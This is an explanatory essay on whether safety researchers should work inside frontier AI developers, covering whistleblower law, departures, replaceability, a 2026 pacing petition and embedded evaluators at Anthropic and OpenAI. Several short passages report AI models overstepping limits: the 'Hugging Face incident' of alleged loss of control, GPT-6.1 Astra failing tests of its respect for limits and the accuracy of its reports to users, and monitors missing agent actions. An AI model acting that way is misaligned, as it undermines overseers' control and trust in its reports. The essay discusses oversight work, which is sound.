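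The European Union protects a much wider group. Its whistleblower directive covers employees, contractors, trainees, job applicants and former staff who learn of a breach through their work, and since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act. They can report inside the company or directly to an authority, and the EU's AI Office has an online tool for anonymous reports. They can also go to the press if earlier reports brought no adequate response in time, or if there is an imminent danger to the public. The main limit is that they must have reasonable grounds to believe someone has broken the law, so they may not be protected if they report a reckless but lawful decision.

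Many of Google DeepMind's safety staff work in London, outside the EU. British law protects workers who disclose a danger to health or safety in the public interest, though it sets stricter conditions for going to the press than for telling an employer or a regulator. It also voids any contract term that would prevent a protected disclosure, so the old bans on criticism in Google DeepMind's contracts can't lawfully stop one. But a researcher may not know that, or may not want to test it in court.

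### Why public departures are weak evidence

Public resignations and dismissals can prove that conflicts happened, but not how common they are. Three people at Anthropic (Sharma, Coxon and Shaya Zarkesh) and two at OpenAI (Achiam and David Robinson) became known for resigning in 2026. Anthropic's three are roughly one in 1,800 of its staff, but the share who have had a serious dispute about safety could be far higher.

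A researcher whose manager listens to an objection and delays a launch has no reason to announce it, so the public hears mostly about objections that failed. That makes conflict seem more common than it is. But someone who loses an argument and leaves for a university may not mention the argument, especially if they want to work with former colleagues again or have equity to sell.

Lists of departures also combine people who left for different reasons. In May 2024, Transformer counted eight people known for their safety concerns who had recently left OpenAI. Kokotajlo and Jan Leike said they had resigned over safety, but OpenAI had dismissed two of the others. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that he suspected many of those who left shared his view that OpenAI was close to AGI and not ready for it, but he could not speak for all of them.

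Comparisons over time are also unreliable. Former OpenAI staff have criticised the company more openly since May 2024, but before then many risked losing their equity for doing so. Part of the increase may come from greater freedom to speak rather than more conflict.

The pacing petition is somewhat better evidence, because it includes people who stayed. Wang counted 1,386 signatories and guessed that they were 8% to 10% of all staff at frontier developers. But people can want the whole industry to slow down without having a dispute with their own employer. An outside organisation could anonymously survey current and former staff about whether they had ever raised a serious safety objection and what happened next, which would also count the people whose managers listened.

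## Whether to work on safety inside a frontier developer

80,000 Hours sums up its advice on joining a frontier AI company as "it's complicated". It thinks some safety jobs there are probably among the most useful jobs anyone could have, but it advises people to avoid most other jobs at these companies unless they trust the leaders enough to "feel awesome" about helping the company succeed.

80,000 Hours has ties to Anthropic through its largest funder, Coefficient Giving. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and later led the rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. 80,000 Hours discloses the funding and the marriage. Its advice has become less favourable to the companies. In 2023, it expected that many jobs advancing AI capabilities, especially junior ones, would do no harm. By August 2024, it had a rule of thumb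 against work that mainly speeds up progress towards very powerful AI, though it allowed exceptions.

### Reasons to join

Safety staff can use stronger models, more computing power and better experimental tools than most outsiders, and can ask the engineers who trained a model why it behaves oddly. How much this helps depends on the project. The workspace research needed Anthropic's cooperation, but most of the experiment with automated researchers did not. Working inside a developer also doesn't guarantee resources, as the Superalignment team found.

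People who write safety procedures benefit from working beside the people who have to follow them, because they can watch a launch and see which steps people skip.

A few careful people may matter most at a company that is otherwise careless. In *Ten people on the inside*, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, imagines a company in a hurry where only about ten employees take the danger of misaligned models seriously. They can't make the company slow down, but they can still put protections in place if these take few resources and cause their colleagues little trouble.

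The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Coefficient Giving for Anthropic in 2025 to help design Claude's character. In his essay on the move, he wrote that companies like Anthropic are building a technology with a significant chance of destroying humanity's future. His case for joining therefore depends on his own work there doing more good than harm, not on the company being harmless.

In 2023, 80,000 Hours listed the chance to shape a company's approach to governance and security among the main advantages of joining. In 2024, it left this out of its summary and warned in the main text that wanting to influence the company's culture or decisions probably shouldn't be a big reason to take a job. It still thinks employees can act as the company's conscience, particularly at a small company. It advises them to spend almost all their time doing their own job well, because managers listen more to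 criticism from a high performer.

The skills and contacts are a more reliable benefit. 80,000 Hours considers these companies among the best places to learn about AI, and thinks that early in a career this can matter more than the immediate effect of the work. Critics reply that hiring is now so selective that anyone who gets an offer could already do good research elsewhere. That is probably true of experienced researchers, but less so of a program manager, who has few other places to learn how a frontier model launch works.

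### Objections and replies

Critics worry most that safety staff help a company compete, and that faster competition leaves everyone less time to prepare. 80,000 Hours finds this a very powerful argument against most jobs at these companies, but thinks that jobs aimed directly at catastrophic risk speed up AI less than the others, and that some may even slow it down.

It also considers whether faster progress could sometimes be safer. If the world keeps building chips while AI research slows, a later breakthrough could be run on far more chips at once, and progress might then be dangerously sudden. The argument's weakness is that frontier developers help pay for the chips. 80,000 Hours noted that Sam Altman's large computing ventures undermined OpenAI's use of the argument.

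An unusually responsible company might also reduce the risk by staying ahead of careless ones. An applicant would then have to identify that company, and 80,000 Hours suggests judging companies by their costly actions, such as large investments in safety, rather than their public statements. It also expects commercial pressure to make the companies behave more alike.

Experts disagree about all this. For an earlier article, 80,000 Hours asked 22 well-informed people whether someone who wants to prevent an AI catastrophe should be open to jobs that also advance capabilities. Eleven replied, and their views varied. 80,000 Hours chose people it knew disagreed, so the replies aren't evidence of which view is more common.

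One respondent compared a single recruit with the roughly 6,000 authors who attended NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in 2021, and argued that one more person would add only 1/6,000 to that effort, while the field of AI safety might gain a future leader. But a researcher at a frontier developer probably advances AI much more than the average conference author does. The respondent also assumed that speeding up AI at that time would do little harm to safety compared with the benefit of being well placed closer to the critical period. That assumption is much weaker now that models do a large part of the research at these companies.

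Another objection is that respected safety researchers make a company look more trustworthy than it is. Some critics believe most safety work at frontier developers enables or excuses building larger models but doesn't solve the problem of aligning systems smarter than people. One reader, commenting on the 2023 version of the 80,000 Hours review, compared these jobs to jobs at an oil company. A reply argued that the comparison fails because a careful AI company could greatly reduce the danger to humanity.

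That reply depends on evidence that the company is careful. A better answer is that people who give a company credibility can also withdraw it. Wiblin argues that AI companies respond to criticism partly because they fear that staff will decide they are working for "the bad guys" and that hiring will become harder. But this fear gives a researcher leverage only if managers believe the researcher might leave.

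Some people want to work at a frontier developer so that they can raise the alarm in an emergency. Critics doubt that a new recruit would know enough to do this, because companies tend to reserve their most sensitive information for senior staff. Someone who goes public will probably lose access to such information, even if the law protects their job. Since they have only one chance, they may wait too long for better proof. Evidence that alarms an expert may also fail to convince anyone else.

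Events in 2026 suggest that an employee who answers an investigator's questions well may do more good than one who waits for a single dramatic moment. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident caused more alarm than any whistleblower did that year, and METR could write it because OpenAI gave it access and assigned staff, including Tomek Korbak, to help. OpenAI later dismissed Korbak, which shows that even helping investigators can be risky.

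### Pay, colleagues and judgement

Some people 80,000 Hours consulted warned that employees may change their minds about AI risk without hearing a good argument for doing so. People tend to adopt the views of those around them, and these companies attract people who already believe in the work. Colleagues can also persuade someone with good arguments, and it is hard to tell from the inside which has happened.

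Pay adds a reason to stay. If a researcher begins to suspect in January that her work does more harm than good, and shares worth $500,000 will vest in December, she has a strong incentive to spend the next 11 months looking for a flaw in her reasoning. She might find a real one, but she would be wise to distrust it. People call such pay "golden handcuffs", and 80,000 Hours reports that some employees stay longer than they think they should because of it.

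Wealth can also make people more independent, because someone whose shares have vested can afford to resign. The staff who signed the July 2026 petition for pacing evidently spoke up despite their pay. But they asked for the whole industry to slow down, which would harm their employer much less than slowing down alone.

80,000 Hours advises people who take these jobs to keep friends outside the company and avoid depending on the salary. The 2023 version of its advice suggested saving enough to cover six to 12 months of living costs. It also tells them to notice if their work changes, and says it has heard of companies encouraging applicants for safety jobs to apply for other roles. It thinks people who are unusually sensitive to incentives and social pressure should probably not work at these companies. This is sensible advice, but the people most sensitive to these pressures may be the least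 likely to realise that they are.

### Whether someone else would do the job anyway

According to 80,000 Hours, saying that somebody else would do a harmful job anyway is a weak defense of taking it, because the company's first choice will probably do the work better than its second choice, and so do more harm. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that the companies are short of talented people, in which case an extra recruit adds to the total amount of work instead of replacing someone.

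An example with invented numbers shows how the argument works. Ana has an offer to do alignment research at a frontier developer, and Ben is next on the list. One point stands for a small, fixed reduction in the risk of catastrophe. In a year, Ana's research would reduce the risk by 10 points but also speed up AI, which would add back 4, so her net benefit is 6. Ben would do 80% as much of both, so his net benefit is 4.8. The value of hiring Ana instead of Ben is

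(10 − 8) − (4 − 3.2) = 1.2.

Now suppose the research speeds up AI so much that Ana's work adds 12 points of risk and Ben's adds 9.6. If Ben would otherwise do the job, the net benefit of Ana taking it is (10 − 8) − (12 − 9.6) = −0.4 points, so she still makes things worse. When one candidate is simply more productive than the other, replaceability makes the effect smaller but doesn't turn a harmful job into a useful one.

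The original numbers still leave out what Ana and Ben would do if they didn't get the job. Suppose Ana could reduce the risk by 5 points a year at a nonprofit and Ben by 3, without speeding up AI.

| Outcome | Work inside the company | Work outside | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana accepts | Ana, 6 | Ben, 3 | 9 |
| Ana declines and Ben gets the job | Ben, 4.8 | Ana, 5 | 9.8 |
| Ana declines and the job stays empty | 0 | Ana and Ben, 8 | 8 |

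Ana should decline if the company would otherwise hire Ben, because she is 2 points better than him outside the company and only 1.2 points better inside it. She should accept if the job would otherwise stay empty. If she is unsure which would happen, she should decline when the chance that the company would hire Ben is above about 56%. Being easy to replace in a useful safety job is therefore a reason to work elsewhere, if the candidate has something good to do there.

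The result also depends heavily on how much the research speeds up AI. If Ana's work added 5 points of risk instead of 4, accepting would be worth 8 in total, no better than leaving the job empty. If it added more than 5, she should decline regardless of what happens to Ben.

Nobody can measure these quantities that precisely, and 80,000 Hours thinks replaceability is usually too hard to model to be an important factor. It also sees a common-sense moral case against doing harmful work yourself, even if someone else would do it anyway. An applicant can at least ask how long the job has been open. 80,000 Hours says safety roles can be very hard to fill, which favours accepting an offer.

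### The staff letter and what followed

The largest attempt by staff to influence the industry in 2026 was *Pacing the Frontier*, a July petition. According to Hindustan Times, it called for an international effort to slow AI development.

Asking every company to slow down together avoids the usual objection that a company that pauses alone will lose to less careful rivals. But no single employer can grant that request, so each company can agree with the letter and wait for the others.

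The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the idea in September, after METR's report on the Hugging Face incident and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a title very similar to the letter's. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes his call as a response to that year's hacking incidents. It reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and President Trump disagreed. The incidents seem to have affected the timing more than the letter did, though the letter probably helped because its proposal was ready when the incidents made people want one.

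The companies then did more to let outsiders examine their work than to slow it down. Anthropic and OpenAI brought in embedded evaluators. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei published a second essay with five things he wants from AI legislation and a list of steps Anthropic had taken on its own. OpenAI published the perplexity of its base models over time, as a possible measure for pacing.

Anthropic's own progress was still accelerating. METR found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast on a capability index since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. Most of the year since October 2025 came before Amodei's essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown. The figures therefore don't show that Anthropic broke a promise, but they don't suggest that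 the essay slowed the company down either.

OpenAI did pause or cancel some work, though mostly for other reasons.

| Decision at OpenAI in 2026 | Main cause | What else may have mattered |
|---|---|---|
| July: stop models in research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet | The Hugging Face incident | Two employees had reportedly warned about poor monitoring months earlier, without success |
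| 7 August: pause internal work with GPT-6 Astra that did not meet stricter security rules | Evaluations by preparedness staff | The recent incident |
| August: pause some reinforcement learning for two weeks and delay the largest run | The incident and the early evidence about Astra, by OpenAI's account | Public attention to the incident |
| 28 September: cancel the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Tests that found problems with the model's respect for its limits and its reports to users | Public alarm about AI agents |

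Safety staff probably supplied important evidence for the last three decisions, but all three came after the incident, when managers had good reason to listen. The two employees reportedly gave their warning before the incident, and it had no effect. There is little in this record to support joining in the expectation of winning arguments when nothing has gone wrong, and more to support joining to have tests and safeguards ready when managers eventually want them.

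Safety staff can also have influence without causing a pause. Anthropic, for example, gave Claude Opus 5.5 stronger biological protections than its staff's formal finding required. Outsiders rarely learn who argued for such a measure, so a list of pauses probably understates what safety staff achieve.

Strong criticism online led Anthropic to partly concede on its draft federal AI bill. Under the draft, as Wiblin describes it, the federal government could halt the training of a model only if the commerce secretary convinced one court in Washington that the risk was imminent, and the order would expire after 45 days. Anthropic said it would rewrite the part that overrides state laws. Wiblin found that the promised changes would let states set standards for evaluators and regulate kill switches, but still not halt training or deployment. He urged Anthropic's staff to keep up the pressure.

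Employees have the most power when many of them threaten to leave at once. At OpenAI in November 2023, such a threat helped bring Altman back after the board dismissed him for alleged dishonesty. Together, staff can evidently overrule a board, but they may not use that power to push for caution.

### Embedded evaluators

People who want to examine a company's models closely no longer always have to work for it. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explains that METR had earlier tried out informal pre-release evaluations with Anthropic, OpenAI and others, which gave it some non-public access and computing credits.

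Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR staff were starting to get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. Evaluators can see more and tell the public what they conclude. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, and admits the comparison is imperfect. One important difference is that a bank doesn't choose its regulator.

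OpenAI had already run a small pilot with METR and Redwood Research that summer, and in November it signed agreements with four organisations. The terms of these arrangements differ considerably.

| | METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, 21 July to 11 August 2026 | Four assessors at OpenAI, agreed November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Six | One from each organisation | Six from Apollo Research for four months; a Transluce team for six weeks; teams from METR and Goodfire |
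| What they may see | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment staff see, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, with an escort and on devices that stayed in the building | Models, data, code and staff selected for each assessment |
| What they may publish | Their findings, without a veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can challenge in public | A broad summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information | Varies; Apollo's reports are subject to redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

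The terms for Anthropic come mainly from a Reuters report published by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic is developing three levels of access, and METR has the highest. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started at that level by reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of the August Risk Report.

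Anthropic withholds model architecture from evaluators because it fears leaks to other companies they may work for. Clubic adds that Anthropic generally tries to share architecture after an internal review if the matter is important enough. METR keeps its embedded team's work separate from the METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

In the summer pilot, OpenAI received a 61-page report that the public has not seen. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, though they expected later evaluations to be more transparent. This restriction is serious because readers can't account for missing evidence unless someone is allowed to tell them it is missing.

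The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports, citing people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over publication on 5 October. Weeks earlier, Amodei had promised evaluators the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Anthropic's position seemed to have softened by 8 October. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

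Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, gave examples of how OpenAI's November terms fall short of Altman's promise. She told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who contacts it without OpenAI's approval. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports OpenAI's reply that assessors can ask to talk to other staff and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time.

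The assessments are also narrow. METR's first one covers misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and OpenAI acknowledges METR had proposed something broader. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of the company's tests for deception, manipulation and similar faults. Mowshowitz points out that Transluce can't publish results about models that exist only inside OpenAI, and that none of the four assessments checks whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. Apollo Research can at least tell readers about the limits of its work, and its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes that right as an essential part of the agreement.

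### How evaluators change the choice

An outside evaluator can disagree with a company in public, which few employees could do safely. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. An employee could have argued the same in an internal review, but the public would probably not have heard.

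Even with this much access, an evaluator may be unable to show readers why it reached a conclusion. METR's review was part of an 11-week study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

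Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that an explanation of what drives the speedup would be commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. That is a good reason to keep training methods secret, but it means the public has to rely on METR's judgement, which is still better than relying on Anthropic's alone. McCandlish also noted that this study began well before the embedded programme and is separate from it.

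Embedded evaluation suits people who mainly want to check whether a company's safety claims are true. At Anthropic, embedded evaluators can now see much of what a risk assessment employee sees, and they have more freedom to speak than an employee does. The trade-off is less favourable at OpenAI, because employees there still see far more of how the company makes decisions than embedded evaluators do.

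People who want to build safeguards usually still have to join the company. An evaluator who finds that a monitor misses half of an agent's actions writes a report, while an employee can rewrite the monitor. Evaluators also depend on employees to tell them where to look. Von Arx said interviews help evaluators find their blind spots, so outside oversight works better when some employees are willing to be candid.

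The companies still choose their evaluators, and most of the arrangements are temporary or at an early stage. OpenAI linked its programme to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged to work with independent evaluators. ITPro reports that OpenAI announced the programme in the same week that California sued it over the Hugging Face incident and other alleged losses of control. If the political pressure fades, the evaluators' access may shrink. Someone considering one of these jobs should ask what happens to it when the current agreement ends.

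### Government institutes, nonprofits and universities

80,000 Hours lists many places outside the companies where people can work on the same risks. Its top options include the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which employ both researchers and governance staff. They can't pay as much as AI companies, so they find it harder to recruit. By the reasoning in Ana's case, a strong candidate may be more valuable there, since the next-best candidate is likely to be further behind.

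A government institute can also do some of the most useful testing, as the UK institute did when it found misbehaviour in GPT-6 Astra that had not appeared in OpenAI's honeypot test. The institute doesn't have to sell the model, so its staff have less reason to hope for a good result. But they need the developer's cooperation to test a model before its release.

Nonprofits such as METR, Apollo and Redwood have less permanent access but can choose their own questions. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, for work that includes investigating AI incidents and evaluating monitoring systems. Universities can study models with public weights, and their researchers can usually publish without asking a company. 80,000 Hours also suggests learning machine learning at companies that build AI products without advancing the most powerful models, where the work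 is less likely to speed up frontier development.

Some critics of the frontier developers think policy is the most neglected area. They want more people to write detailed proposals now, so that governments have something to adopt when a crisis makes them willing to act. The history of *Pacing the Frontier* supports this, since company leaders took up an idea that staff had worked out before the public alarm began. Think tanks such as RAND and GovAI do this work, and a technical background is useful there because a rule about AI training has to describe something an inspector can measure.

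People can move between these jobs, though ties to a past employer may limit their options. 80,000 Hours warns that governments and independent evaluators may hesitate to hire someone who still has a financial stake in an AI company. Anthropic says its evaluators should not own its shares, and OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A researcher who leaves Anthropic for METR might therefore have to sell their Anthropic shares before assessing it, and restrictions on sales after the stock market listing could delay that by months.
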